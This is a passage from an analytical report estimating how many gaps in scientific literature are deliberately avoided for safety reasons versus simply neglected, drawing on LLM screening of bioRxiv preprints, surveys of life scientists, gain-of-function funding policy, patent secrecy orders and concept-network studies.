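Rejections could be rare because few hazardous papers exist, or because journals publish the ones they receive. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence for the second explanation in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*. They screened 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, a server where biologists post papers without waiting for peer review.

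A word filter first searched titles and abstracts for terms such as the names of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and kept 2,361 preprints, or 4.5 per cent. GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, then scored the 1,000 most recent of these from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine criteria covered dual-use research of concern, three covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, and five were the team's own measures of how much practical detail an abstract disclosed. The model scored each preprint three times, with the criteria in a different order each time, and the team flagged a preprint if its average score on any criterion reached 3.

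In the sample, 232 preprints (23.2 per cent) were flagged. If the sample is typical of everything that passed the word filter, about 1 per cent of all the preprints would be flagged. Only 114 were flagged on the dual-use criteria, which implies about 0.5 per cent of all the preprints. That is still about 13 times the share that Nature's editors flagged, although the two groups applied different standards to different papers nearly two decades apart.

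A score of 3 is easy to reach. The instructions allow it for indirect evidence, which can include an experimental design even if the abstract reports no dangerous result. One of the pandemic criteria requires only that the pathogen could plausibly spread widely among people, so a harmless study of such a pathogen might meet it. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a bat coronavirus paper that the method flagged on three criteria, even though they consider its purpose legitimate. They do not claim that the flagged preprints are dangerous or that their authors were careless.

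The scores also varied between runs. The team measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It ranged from 0.33 to just under 0.80 across the 17 criteria. Eight criteria reached 0.67 (one only after rounding), the usual minimum for tentative conclusions, and none reached the 0.80 expected for firm ones. Several criteria are named differently in the agreement results and the model's instructions, so it is hard to tell which hazards the model judged consistently. A second model gave the word-filtered preprints an average score of 0.19, compared with 1.16 from GPT-4.1, so a different model might have produced a very different share.

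Two control groups had low average scores, as the team had hoped. The average was 0.020 for 500 bioRxiv preprints that the word filter had excluded, and 0.001 for 500 preprints from a server used mainly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists. So the method does not rate all research as dangerous. But the controls don't test whether it can distinguish a dangerous study of a pathogen from a harmless one, and the team did no large-scale comparison with human judgement.

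The controls also provide little evidence about what the word filter missed. If one in 200 of the excluded preprints deserved a flag, the full set would contain about 250 such preprints, but a sample of 500 would contain only two or three, too few to change the average much. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They read only titles and abstracts, which leave out most technical detail, and covered only English-language preprints on one server. Their method measures what information is available, not whether anyone could use it to do harm.

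### Why reviewers find so little

Rappert argues that a major reason for the low counts is that reviewers usually judge one proposal or manuscript at a time. Since most papers add only a little to earlier ones, somebody can often argue that the danger was already public. The 2005 papers on the 1918 flu virus, for example, followed a long series of funded and published studies that reviewers could have questioned years earlier. By 2005, reviewers were deciding only whether to publish the latest results.

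Review also depends on scientists noticing hazards in their own work. Harris reports that British researchers held seminars with some 3,000 life scientists between 2004 and 2008 and found that very few had thought about how others might misuse their research. Harris also sees conflicts of interest throughout the process. Researchers want to publish, members of review committees may be lenient with colleagues who could later review them, and funders may not want to restrict work they have paid for.

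Rappert finds that when somebody does notice a hazard, reviewers ask for much less proof of benefits than of risks. They assume that research will do some good eventually, but expect anyone who objects to provide evidence of the danger. Doing that properly would mean estimating the chance that unknown people will use one finding to build an unspecified weapon at an unspecified time, and nobody has a reliable method for this. Many scientists also believe that knowledge cannot be contained once it exists. A security concern can even count in a study's favour, because a newly recognised threat seems to call for research into defences.

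Rappert admits that this is an interpretation of a patchy record, and he does not test how much each factor contributes. He also writes that formal civilian reviews since 2003 had apparently never ultimately found that a study's risks outweighed its benefits. The two rejections that Nightingale describes are hard to reconcile with that claim.

Even if Rappert is right, most of his explanations do not imply more deliberate gaps. If reviewers overlook hazards through low awareness, or give them too little weight because they favour benefits, then more hazardous work is published than the counts suggest, which supports the view that deliberate gaps are rare. His point about lines of research suggests the opposite. A funder that prefers one programme to another for safety reasons can leave a subject unstudied without refusing a proposal on security grounds, and none of the counts would include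 that choice.

### Work that never reaches a reviewer

The counts so far cover only work that somebody had at least proposed, and the journal counts cover only finished manuscripts. The journal counts are good evidence that restraint at publication is rare. Preprints make review even easier to avoid. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* (Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2021) points out that posting one removes a late opportunity to catch a hazard. It also cites an index that rates review of research on especially dangerous pathogens as adequate in only 1 per cent of countries. Work from the other countries is presumably more likely to be published without adequate review, which again leaves fewer gaps at this stage.

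The counts do not include researchers who decided against an experiment before proposing it. Suppose specialists can foresee 100 hazardous experiments, and at least one team publishes each of 60, while everyone who thinks of the other 40 decides against them. The journals' records would contain at least 60 papers and no rejections, whether researchers had avoided 4 experiments, 40 or 400.

The same example also gives the sceptic some support. A deliberate gap lasts only while everyone able to do the work holds back or keeps the results secret. If nine teams in ten avoid an experiment and the tenth publishes it, a literature search will find the paper. Deliberate gaps could therefore be rare even if individual scientists often hold back.

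The base rate is the share of gaps that are deliberate, so the 1 per cent of bioRxiv preprints that were flagged doesn't measure it either. Each flagged preprint is evidence against a gap at that exact point in the literature, because somebody did the work and posted it, but it is weaker evidence about nearby questions. Researchers in a subject with hundreds of hazardous-looking papers may avoid nothing, or they may publish freely up to a limit they all recognise. In the second case, the experiments they avoid would be gaps in a crowded field, which Relative Neighbor Density may score highly.

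## How much dangerous research is avoided or kept secret before any review?

The only way to count the experiments that scientists drop before proposing them is to ask the scientists. The US National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) surveyed life scientists in 2007. The National Research Council's *A Survey of Attitudes and Actions on Dual Use Research* (2009) reports that 260 of 1,744 life scientists, about one in seven, had changed their research in some way because they worried that somebody might misuse it for bioterrorism.

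Specialists had expected far fewer. The National Academies' chapter *Results of the Survey* describes an informal poll at a biosecurity forum in Budapest in March 2008. Of the 59 participants, 43 guessed that fewer than ten US life scientists had done anything of the kind.

### What the scientists gave up

The questionnaire offered nine possible changes, and most of them would leave no gap in the literature.

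| Change | Respondents (of 1,744) | Likely effect on the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Decided against a specific project or experiment | 69 | Work not done |
| Decided against seeking funding for a project | 58 | Work probably not done |
| Left a research area altogether | 49 | Work not done by that person |
| Decided against submitting a manuscript | 24 | Work done but probably unpublished |
| Decided against presenting at a conference | 31 | Little, if a paper followed |
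| Modified a manuscript | 38 | Some details missing |
| Modified a conference presentation | 40 | Little |
| Decided against working with particular people | 72 | Unclear |
| Limited conversations about the research | 156 | Little |

The first three rows matter most here, but adding them would count some people more than once. The chapter also gives the correlation between each pair of answers, which is enough to work out the overlaps. If *a* people gave one answer, *b* gave another and *c* gave both, out of *N* in total, the correlation is:

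φ = (N × c − a × b) / √(a × b × (N − a) × (N − b))

For dropping a project (69 people) and leaving an area (49), φ is 0.37, so *c*, the number who did both, must be 23. By the same calculation, of the 58 people who decided against seeking funding, 27 also dropped a project and 25 also left an area. The number who did at least one of the three is 69 + 58 + 49 − 23 − 27 − 25, or 101, plus the number who did all three, which is at most 23. So between 101 and 124 respondents, or 6 to 7 per cent, had avoided some research because of bioterrorism.

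That is still much more restraint than Rappert found in the records of journals and funders, and 24 people in this one survey had withheld their own manuscript. The National Academies also mention an NIH proposal that the applicants withdrew after reviewers raised dual-use concerns. Such a withdrawal leaves a research gap but isn't counted as a refusal.

The survey has serious weaknesses, however. AAAS emailed 10,000 members, of whom 1,954 answered some of the questions and 1,570 (16 per cent) completed the questionnaire. It had email addresses for only 24,194 of nearly 65,000 life scientists, according to *Approach*, the National Academies' chapter on methods. AAAS also separated names from answers to protect anonymity, so nobody could check how respondents differed from non-respondents. The committee warned against applying the results to US life scientists in general.

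People with a personal interest in the subject may have been more likely to reply. A quarter of respondents had at some time worked with select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the US government controls most tightly. The committee estimated that fewer than 10 per cent of working life scientists could legally be doing so. Part of the difference may come from work that predated the controls or involved exempt quantities. If none of the people who did not answer had avoided any research, the 101 to 124 who had would be only about 1 per cent of the 10,000.

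Among respondents who thought their current research had dual-use potential, 38 per cent had made at least one of the nine changes, compared with 11 per cent of the others. This fits the idea that deliberate gaps are concentrated in a few fields, but some of the nine changes, such as guarded conversations, don't necessarily leave a gap in the research.

The questionnaire had no questions about what the abandoned projects were or whether another laboratory later did them. It also covered only deliberate misuse, so it would have missed anyone who dropped an experiment for fear of an accident.

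Some scientists may give up dangerous work because the rules are burdensome. The National Academies cite a 2006 survey in which all 28 respondents had dropped at least one project on a select agent in response to new biosecurity regulations. In the 2007 survey, only 24 per cent of those who had worked with select agents had changed anything because of fears of misuse. The two groups aren't comparable, but the contrast suggests that regulations may stop more projects than fears of misuse do. It is debatable whether the resulting gaps are deliberate, since the scientists dropped the work to avoid the paperwork, even though the government wrote the rules because the work was dangerous.

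### What later surveys asked

No later survey seems to have repeated the question about abandoned projects. *Unmet Expectations* (Greene, Relman and Palmer, 2025) comes closest. It analysed answers that 127 researchers at one US university gave in early 2022. The survey asked how often they thought about the risks of laboratory accidents, deliberate misuse of material from the laboratory, and the release of information that others could misuse. Among postdoctoral researchers, students and staff, the most common answer for each of the two misuse risks was never or almost never. Only 13 per cent of participants had received any training on deliberate misuse.

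If most life scientists never think about misuse, few can be avoiding experiments because of it. But hardly any of these researchers handled dangerous organisms. Of the 102 who gave their laboratory's safety level, four worked at the second-highest level and none at the highest. A Swiss study, *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, found that awareness varied greatly with the work people did. Scientists who worked with harmful infectious agents said biosecurity was already part of how they designed their research, while participants from most other fields thought their colleagues had little awareness of misuse. Deliberate gaps could therefore be very rare across the life sciences and fairly common in a few specialities.

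Greene and colleagues asked a small group a more relevant question, whether there is any conceivable life-science research not worth pursuing because others might misuse the results. They chose not to report the answers because the four items measuring this opinion were not consistent enough with one another.

### When a whole field holds back

A research gap lasts only while everyone able to do the work holds back, so collective restraint is more likely to leave one than a single scientist's decision. Flu researchers' voluntary pause in 2012 covered one virus. From October 2014 to December 2017, the US paused funding for work expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. When the funding pause ended, Francis Collins, then the director of NIH, said it had halted 21 projects, ten of which had since received exceptions. Even all 21 were a tiny part of the research NIH pays for,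 and the teams could apply again once the pause was over.

Current US policy is much broader. In May 2025 an executive order told agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research", experiments that make a biological agent more harmful. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the order came a day before an earlier policy on risky pathogen research was due to take effect. The United States Government (2026) issued the replacement policy on 20 July. It bans federal funding for research that aims to produce any of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of doing so, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent spread more easily or a vaccine less effective. Research that might lead to one of them can receive funding only after a new federal panel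 has reviewed it.

NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice dated 28 July, keeps every project NIH had already flagged on hold until the agency issues its own requirements, due by mid-November. Neither document gives the number of these projects. The new panel must publish a report on its recommendations each year, so official figures may follow.

Those figures will be hard to interpret. The policy also bans federal money for any life-science research in "countries of concern", even if it is harmless, so a total of all the projects it stops would mix deliberate gaps with gaps that have more to do with foreign relations. The policy may also deter people from proposing work that the panel would have allowed. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a working paper, urges agencies to adopt objective criteria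 for deciding what falls under the ban. Without them, a cautious researcher may well drop a borderline project before the panel hears of it.

A ban on federal funding doesn't by itself keep a result out of the literature. The United States Government acknowledges that stopping all the research it covers in the country would take further legislation, and laboratories abroad can use other money. The ban also doesn't remove existing papers. Wain-Hobson points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that it covers experiments like the H5N1 studies and the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus, all of which a literature search can find. The gaps would be in the follow-up studies that nobody may now do with federal funds.

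Purely computational research is mostly exempt from review, even if it designs new biological agents. Over time, the literature could accumulate computer models whose predictions have, for safety reasons, never been tested in a laboratory. An AI scientist pipeline might misidentify the missing tests as obvious next steps. Nobody has studied whether this happens.

### Mirror-image bacteria

Mirror bacteria, which do not exist, are the clearest recent example of something a field has agreed not to create. Many of the molecules in living things can take two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, and known life consistently builds its proteins from one form and its DNA from the other. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards such organisms, argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should create one unless compelling evidence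 emerged that it would be safe. They feared that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise it. A footnote in the 2026 policy adopts the same position, counting the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research.

However, nobody yet knows how to build a mirror bacterium, and the 38 scientists thought it would take at least a decade. So the gap existed before anyone called for restraint, and it would remain for now even if they withdrew the call. It will become purely deliberate only when someone has the means to close it. For other deliberate gaps too, a technical obstacle and a decision to stay away may overlap for years.

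This case is also unusually public. A search on the subject would return the *Science* article and the discussion that followed it, but the scientists in the 2007 survey who dropped a project may have told nobody. Well-known cases are therefore a poor guide to how many stay private.

### Work that exists but cannot be found

Sometimes research is done but kept secret. Physicists did this with nuclear fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei that makes atomic bombs possible. After its discovery in December 1938, papers on fission came out rapidly, although the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to hold back. In 1940 American physicists set up a committee to review papers of possible military value, and authors agreed to delay them. Several appeared only after the war, marked with the dates the journal had originally received them.

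By the usual account, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked through foreign journals in early 1942 to see how others had responded to his discovery about fission. He found no response and almost nothing new on fission, and he noticed that the field's leading researchers had stopped publishing. He concluded from the missing papers that the Americans were working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin to say so. His letter was not the only warning, since Soviet spies had already sent reports of the British work.

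Flyorov drew the right conclusion because he knew how busy the field had been and who had been working in it. A novelty check run on the same journals probably wouldn't flag the silence as suspicious. Relative Neighbor Density, for example, has no term for dates in its formula, so it can't distinguish a subject where publication suddenly stopped from one where little was ever published. An unpublished fission experiment from 1941 might have looked like a promising gap among the papers of 1939.

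The botulinum toxin sequence withheld in 2013 was a much smaller omission, because a search could still find the two papers on the toxin. Within two years, other researchers had published the sequence and shown that an existing antitoxin worked. This kind of secrecy is temporary, so a count of withheld research taken in 2013 would have been out of date by 2016.

### Patents and classified research

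Secret patent applications are easier to count. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the commissioner for patents must issue a secrecy order if the head of an interested US agency decides that publishing an invention would harm national security. While the order is in force, the patent office does not publish the application or grant a patent.

IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) puts the number of patent applications placed under secrecy orders at about 50 of the 600,000 received each year, or one in 12,000. The total in force is much larger, because old orders seldom end. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, obtained patent office data showing 5,792 orders in effect at the end of September 2018. The office had imposed 85 orders in the previous year and rescinded 77. At that pace, clearing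 the existing orders would take about 75 years even if the office issued no more.

A speaker in the video *Your patent sucks* gives a total of 6,543 orders for fiscal 2025 and says that only 18 orders that year covered inventions in which the government had no contract or other interest. These figures are plausible given the 2018 total, but the video is not an official source.

Secrecy orders are only a rough guide to deliberate gaps. The government has not released its criteria, and the Federation of American Scientists could say only that most of the inventions seem to have military uses. Some orders may protect an advantage over rivals, such as a better radar, rather than prevent a disaster. Many novelty checks also search only academic papers, so an order affects them only if it stops a paper that the inventor would otherwise have written.

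Classified research may well be a larger hidden body of work, but agencies do not publish lists of secret studies, and there seems to be no public count of them. Counts of classified documents would not help much, since one project can produce thousands of documents and one document can cover many projects.

### Restricted data and filtered training sets

AI developers and biologists have recently begun to consider withholding hazardous material from AI models as well as from people. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* describes a framework for controlling access to some infectious-disease data. The framework was proposed in February 2026 and endorsed by more than 100 researchers. It would leave most biological data open and restrict only the small part that would materially increase the potential for misuse. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, one of the framework's authors, told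 Axios that some developers already leave viral data out of training. They have to guess which data are dangerous because no expert guidance exists.

Restricting a dataset would not hide papers already published about it. It could reduce later studies, since fewer teams would have the data, although the framework is meant to let legitimate researchers keep their access. Any resulting gaps would be deliberate but hard to recognise, because a search would find the original papers and very little after them, just as it would for a subject that had gone out of fashion.

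Filtered training data could also make published work look new to a novelty check. Co-Scientist's first review, for example, involves no search, so it depends on what the model learned in training. If the developer had removed papers on a hazardous subject, the model might not recognise an idea that somebody had already published. This is an inference from how the systems work, and no published experiment seems to have tested it.

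There are reasons to expect the effect to be small. If an idea wrongly passes the first review, the literature search that follows should still find the paper. A model trained without text on a subject is also less likely to propose ideas about it. The exclusions Pannu describes mainly concern models trained on DNA, while novelty checks use general language models. Some developers of general models have experimented with removing text about weapons from their training data, but that is a narrower category than hazardous research.

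A mistake of this kind would increase the number of hazardous ideas that pass a novelty check, but not the base rate of research gaps, because the paper exists. Anyone studying those ideas would need to separate published work that a model failed to recall from work that nobody had published.

### Why the counts cannot be added together

The numbers of abandoned projects, halted grants and secret patents cannot be added up to give the number of deliberate gaps. They are counts of different things, and nobody has collected the information needed to convert any of them into gaps.

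| Evidence | What it counts | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 survey | People | How many projects each person dropped, how many dropped the same one, and whether others published it |
| 2014–2017 funding pause | Funded projects | How many questions each project covered, and how many teams answered them later |
| 2026 funding ban | Classes of experiment | How many feasible studies fall into each class, and who else might do them |
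| Call against mirror bacteria | One topic | How many separate ideas the topic contains |
| Secrecy orders | Patent applications | Which orders respond to danger, and which inventions would have led to papers |
| Fission papers of the 1940s | One field, for a few years | How many results physicists withheld |
| Botulinum sequence | One part of a result | Nothing, but the gap has closed |

Several of these sources could also count the same decision. If a virologist left the field after NIH suspended their grant in 2014, they would appear both in the records of the pause and in any later survey of scientists who had changed direction.

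Calculating the base rate also requires the total number of research gaps of every kind, and only the patent figures include a similar total. Even there, the rate of one application in 12,000 covers only inventions that somebody completed and tried to patent. The 2007 survey did not ask how many projects respondents had dropped for other reasons, such as running out of money or finding the idea dull, so we can't tell from it whether fear of misuse accounts for one abandoned project in ten or one in a thousand.

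The denominator depends on how finely a pipeline divides a subject. If it counts creating a mirror bacterium as one of 10,000 gaps in synthetic biology, that topic contributes 0.01 per cent to the base rate. If it generates 200 variations on the same experiment and divides the other subjects no further, the topic contributes about 2 per cent, even though researchers have not avoided any more work.

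## How common are gaps that have nothing to do with danger?

Nobody keeps a list of every possible research question. The nearest substitute is a concept network, which some researchers build to forecast future research. Each node is a research concept, and a link joins two concepts if a paper mentions both. If a pair has no link, none of the papers used to build the network mentions both concepts.

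### Nearly every combination is unstudied

Gu and Krenn (2024), in *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs*, describe a network of 123,128 concepts that they built for SciMuse, a system that suggests research projects. They linked any two concepts that appeared together in the title or abstract of a paper, using more than 58 million papers from all fields. The number of possible pairs among *n* concepts is n(n − 1) / 2, which here gives:

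123,128 × 123,127 / 2 ≈ 7.58 billion

About 168 million of these pairs, or 2.2 per cent, have a link. The other 97.8 per cent, roughly 7.41 billion pairs, have none.

Networks built from other material give similar results. *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs* (Gu and Krenn, 2024) used a narrower list of concepts from optics and quantum physics. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013) linked chemicals that appeared in the same biomedical article. *Bridging Concepts* (Yoon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) built small networks, each from the papers of one computing conference, including CIKM.

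| Network | Concepts | Linked pairs | Unlinked share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciMuse, all fields | 123,128 | 168 million | 97.8% |
| Optics and quantum physics | 37,960 | 26 million | 96.3% |
| Biomedical chemicals, to 2008 | 181,078 | 84.7 million | 99.5% |
| CIKM conference, to 2023 | 6,544 | 74,887 | 99.7% |

The unlinked share is high because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of links. Doubling the list of concepts roughly quadruples the pairs, but each paper mentions only a few concepts. The average SciMuse concept has links to about 2,700 others, out of a possible 123,127. Foster and colleagues found 22 untried links between chemicals for every known one in 1983, and 188 by 2008. In *Explainable Forecasting of Scientific Breakthroughs from Concept Network Dynamics* (2026), Maillart, Chataing and colleagues note the same effect in research on quantum computers.

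The exact share of unlinked pairs depends on how the network's builders define a link and which papers they include. The CIKM network covers only 2,254 papers, so researchers may have published on many of its unlinked pairs elsewhere. Maillart and colleagues drew a link for 2023 only if at least seven publications mentioned both concepts, so a pair with six publications counts as unlinked.

### Why most unlinked pairs should not count

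A missing combination is a useful research gap only if somebody could ask a sensible question about it, and most pairs drawn at random from a list of 123,128 concepts would fail that test. Even a careful ranking can put odd pairs first. Gu and Krenn trained a neural network to predict which unlinked pairs in optics and quantum physics would be cited most, and applied it to all 694 million. The top pair was "renewable energy" and "cancer cell", which they call a very high-risk bet. They also followed 10 million randomly chosen pairs that had no link in 2019. By 2022 these averaged 0.029 citations each, so researchers must have published nothing on nearly all of them, or only work that nobody cited.

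That average doesn't prove the pairs were meaningless, because a neglected but worthwhile pair would also have no citations. But Foster and colleagues accept that scientists may be able to dismiss an overwhelming share of untried chemical links without an experiment. Some unlinked pairs may also be two names for the same thing, since authors who use one name have little reason to use the other.

Expert ratings give a rough idea of how often a combination of concepts can be made interesting. Gu and Krenn had GPT-4 write proposals for collaborations between pairs of research group leaders at Germany's Max Planck Society. One leader from each pair rated the proposal from 1 (not interesting) to 5 (very interesting). These 110 leaders rated 4,451 proposals and gave 24.9 per cent of them a 4 or 5. The most common rating was 1. Proposals built around randomly chosen concept pairs did about as well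 as the rest, with 25.2 per cent rated 4 or 5.

The share of the 7.41 billion unlinked pairs worth studying is presumably well below a quarter. The random pairs came from the two leaders' own recent papers, and GPT-4 had instructions to criticise and revise each idea until the concepts fitted together. Leaders also tended to give lower ratings when the proposed collaborator worked in a more distant field, so pairs drawn from the whole of science would presumably be rated much lower. An interesting proposal may also be impossible to carry out.

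Concept networks also miss many real gaps, because two linked concepts can still have unanswered questions between them. If the four papers on the imaginary Tarn padlock mention both its spring and its pins, the network links those concepts, even though nobody has studied how to open the lock without a key. Deliberate gaps in crowded fields would often be like this. A count of unlinked pairs therefore includes billions of combinations that nobody would want to study and may miss many of the experiments that people avoid.

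### What happens to little-studied genes

Ordinary neglect is easier to see in research on human genes, because the list of genes that code for proteins is finite (about 20,000) and each gene plausibly does something. *Functionally Enigmatic Genes* reported that after two decades of intensive work, more than a third of these genes still had almost no literature or known function.

In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (2018), Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues tried to predict how many papers had been published on each of 12,948 genes. They gave a statistical model 430 physical, chemical and biological features of the genes, such as a gene's length and the amount of protein that cells make from it. The model's ranking of genes by number of papers had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. When the researchers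 added the number of papers on related genes in other species, the correlation rose to 0.87.

The features that best predicted how much a gene had been studied were ones that affect how easily scientists can study it with older laboratory methods. Early choices then persisted, and the 16 per cent of genes that scientists had described by 1991 still accounted for 49 per cent of the literature in 2015. The most studied genes were three to five times more likely than the least studied to show genetic signs of importance, but they received 13 times as much attention. Stoeger and colleagues estimated that, at the rate scientists were then publishing studies of single genes, it would take at least five decades to study all genes sufficiently.

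Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, studied when scientists drop understudied genes from their research. They examined experiments that test thousands of genes at once, and compared the genes that gave a statistically significant result with those named in the title or abstract of the resulting paper. In 148 studies of gene activity, 18,295 genes gave such a result at least once, but only 161 of them were named in a title or abstract. In 15 studies that disabled genes one by one, 9,268 genes gave such a result and 18 were named. The named genes were already much better studied than the rest, and later papers that cited these studies also focused mostly on well-studied genes.

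An abstract can't name thousands of genes, and a significant result in one experiment is weak evidence that a gene deserves its own study. Richardson and colleagues cite a stronger example, from a US government programme on Alzheimer's disease. Of the genes the programme identified as promising treatment targets, 44 per cent had never appeared in the title or abstract of a paper on the disease. Many novelty checks cover only titles and abstracts, so they could rate a study of such a gene as new even if the data behind it were already in a public database.

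Richardson and colleagues found that papers on less-studied genes typically receive more citations, though fear of wasting a career on an obscure gene may still explain some of the neglect. They tested 45 possible influences on which genes authors chose to name, and 33 were statistically associated with the choice. One of the strongest was whether a public repository held a ready-made piece of DNA for working with the gene.

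Eswaran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility*, found that a small group of genes still dominates the literature. They compared the 500 most studied genes with a random sample from the less-studied half. The less-studied genes were typically about a quarter as active and tended to work in fewer tissues, which probably makes them harder to study.

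These researchers all inferred causes from publication records and did not ask scientists why they had not studied a gene. But a gene's length or activity level has no obvious connection to the danger of studying it, so fear of misuse is unlikely to explain more than a tiny part of the neglect.

### Why scientists stay with familiar problems

Foster and colleagues found a similar preference for known relationships in biomedical chemistry. They built a network from 6.5 million abstracts and classified each link in articles published from 1983 to 2008. Of these, 85.8 per cent repeated a known relationship between two chemicals, 12.4 per cent joined known chemicals for the first time, and 1.8 per cent involved a chemical new to the network. The proportions changed little over that period, even though the number of untried links grew much faster than the number of known ones.

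Foster and colleagues explain this as a reasonable response to risk. Articles that only repeated known links received 8.38 citations on average, while those with at least one new link between known chemicals received 11.00. A scientist who wants as many citations as possible should therefore try a new link only if it is at least 76 per cent (8.38 / 11.00) as likely to succeed as a familiar one. Articles that introduced a new chemical averaged 12.90 citations, which lowers the threshold to 65 per cent. The researchers think the real chances are probably below these thresholds, which would make familiar problems the safer choice for most careers.

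They could not measure failure directly, because failed projects rarely produce papers. Their method also counts a link as repeated whenever two chemicals appear together again, even if the new article is about a different question, so the 85.8 per cent figure overstates how often scientists repeat themselves.

Unpublished failures also create gaps. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* reports that scientists connect only a small percentage of known facts about compounds, genes and diseases. It suggests that scientists may lack resources or interest, or that many combinations give negative results.

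### Subjects that scientists avoid for political reasons

Some scientists deliberately avoid a subject because of politics. In 2003 a US congressman tried to defund five NIH grants, four of them on sexual behaviour. The vote narrowly failed, but a congressional committee then sent NIH a list of more than 250 other grants, most of them on sex, drug use and HIV. NIH defended all the research, and nobody lost a grant.

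For *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) interviewed 30 of the researchers whose work had come under attack, then sent a questionnaire to all 162. Of the 82 who replied, almost a quarter had changed the research itself. Seven per cent had reframed studies to make them less sensitive, and 17 per cent, about 14 people, had dropped studies or decided not to renew them. The subjects they avoided included abortion, condom use and the sexual health of adolescents.

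About half of the researchers also removed words such as "gay" and "needle-exchange" from later grant applications. One researcher told Kempner, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". If researchers used the same wording in published abstracts, a keyword search could miss their work and show a gap where there was none.

The sample was small and included only people who had already won NIH grants. They were recalling events from two or three years earlier, and Kempner warns that the results cannot show that the controversy caused the changes. People with strong feelings may have been more likely to reply, and three people declined to take part because they feared someone might subpoena the data. Reviewing earlier work, Kempner writes that scientists have rarely organised to suppress research they thought dangerous, and that they more often censor themselves for practical reasons.

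A much larger survey took place in late 2025, after 21 US states had passed laws restricting how universities teach subjects such as race and gender. Ithaka S+R's *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers* reports that 20 per cent of 4,003 researchers had avoided certain topics in the previous five years because of changes in state law or policy. The figure was 29 per cent in the states with such laws. Researchers in education and nursing were among the most likely to have avoided a topic, and mathematicians among the least likely.

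These figures are well above the 6 to 7 per cent of respondents in the 2007 survey of life scientists who had avoided some research because of bioterrorism. But Ithaka S+R emailed more than 225,000 people and had a response rate of 2.98 per cent. If nobody outside the 4,003 had avoided a topic, the true share would be about 0.4 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for the 2007 survey under the same assumption. The questions on academic freedom were part of a general survey about research, which may have reduced the chance that only worried people replied. Even so, we can't tell from these two surveys which kind of avoidance is more common among individuals.

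Cancelled projects are easier to compare. According to Ithaka S+R, NIH and the National Science Foundation cancelled or suspended 7,840 grants in 2025, disproportionately on subjects such as diversity, vaccination policy and climate change. The 2014 pause on risky virus research halted 21 projects. Courts and agencies later reversed some of the 2025 decisions, and scientists elsewhere may answer the same questions, so neither total is a count of gaps. But the difference is large enough to suggest that governments stop far more research for political reasons than for fear of its results.

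Whether a gap counts as political or deliberate sometimes depends on how danger is defined. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* concludes that censorship by scientists who worry about harm is common, but much of its evidence concerns controversial ideas. In surveys in the US, the UK and Canada, between 9 and 25 per cent of academics and 43 per cent of PhD students supported campaigns to dismiss scholars who reported controversial findings. These answers measure support for punishing colleagues, not how many subjects researchers have dropped. Still, a scientist who withholds a finding because it might encourage discrimination has judged it harmful. Anyone who counts that harm as danger will find more deliberate gaps than someone who counts only weapons, epidemics and similar disasters.

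### What counts as one gap

Ordinary neglect very probably outnumbers deliberate gaps by a wide margin, as the sceptics suppose. How wide depends on what counts as a gap. Imagine that science contains 1,000 deliberate gaps, each matching one unlinked pair in the SciMuse network. Imagine also that all 1,000 are plausible subjects for research. The base rate then changes enormously with the share of unlinked pairs that count as plausible:

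| Pairs that count as gaps | Number of gaps | Share that are deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| All unlinked pairs | 7.41 billion | 1 in 7.4 million |
| One unlinked pair in 10,000 | 741,000 | 1 in 741 |
| One unlinked pair in a million | 7,410 | About 1 in 7 |

Counting groups of three concepts instead of pairs could lower the share even further. Most proposals combine more than two concepts, and the 123,128 concepts in SciMuse form about 311 trillion possible groups of three.

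Plausible proposals are a better unit than concept pairs for judging an AI scientist pipeline, because a language model asked for research ideas rarely joins two concepts at random. Using proposals weakens the sceptic's case, but probably by less than the last row implies. Richardson and colleagues sorted papers on genes by 602 disease-related terms. Pairing each of 20,000 genes with each term gives about 12 million questions of the form "does this gene affect this disease?" Even if only one in 100 were both worth asking and unanswered, there would be 120,000 ordinary gaps of this type alone. For one gap in ten to be deliberate, there would then have to be more than 13,000 deliberate gaps, and more still if other kinds of ordinary gap were counted.

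That estimate is for science as a whole, but most pipelines work on a subject the user has chosen. A pipeline applied to the genes behind a common disease may never encounter a deliberate gap. In research on a single dangerous pathogen, the questions that specialists avoid make up a larger share of the open questions because there are far fewer ordinary ones.

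## Do novelty and hazard tend to coincide?

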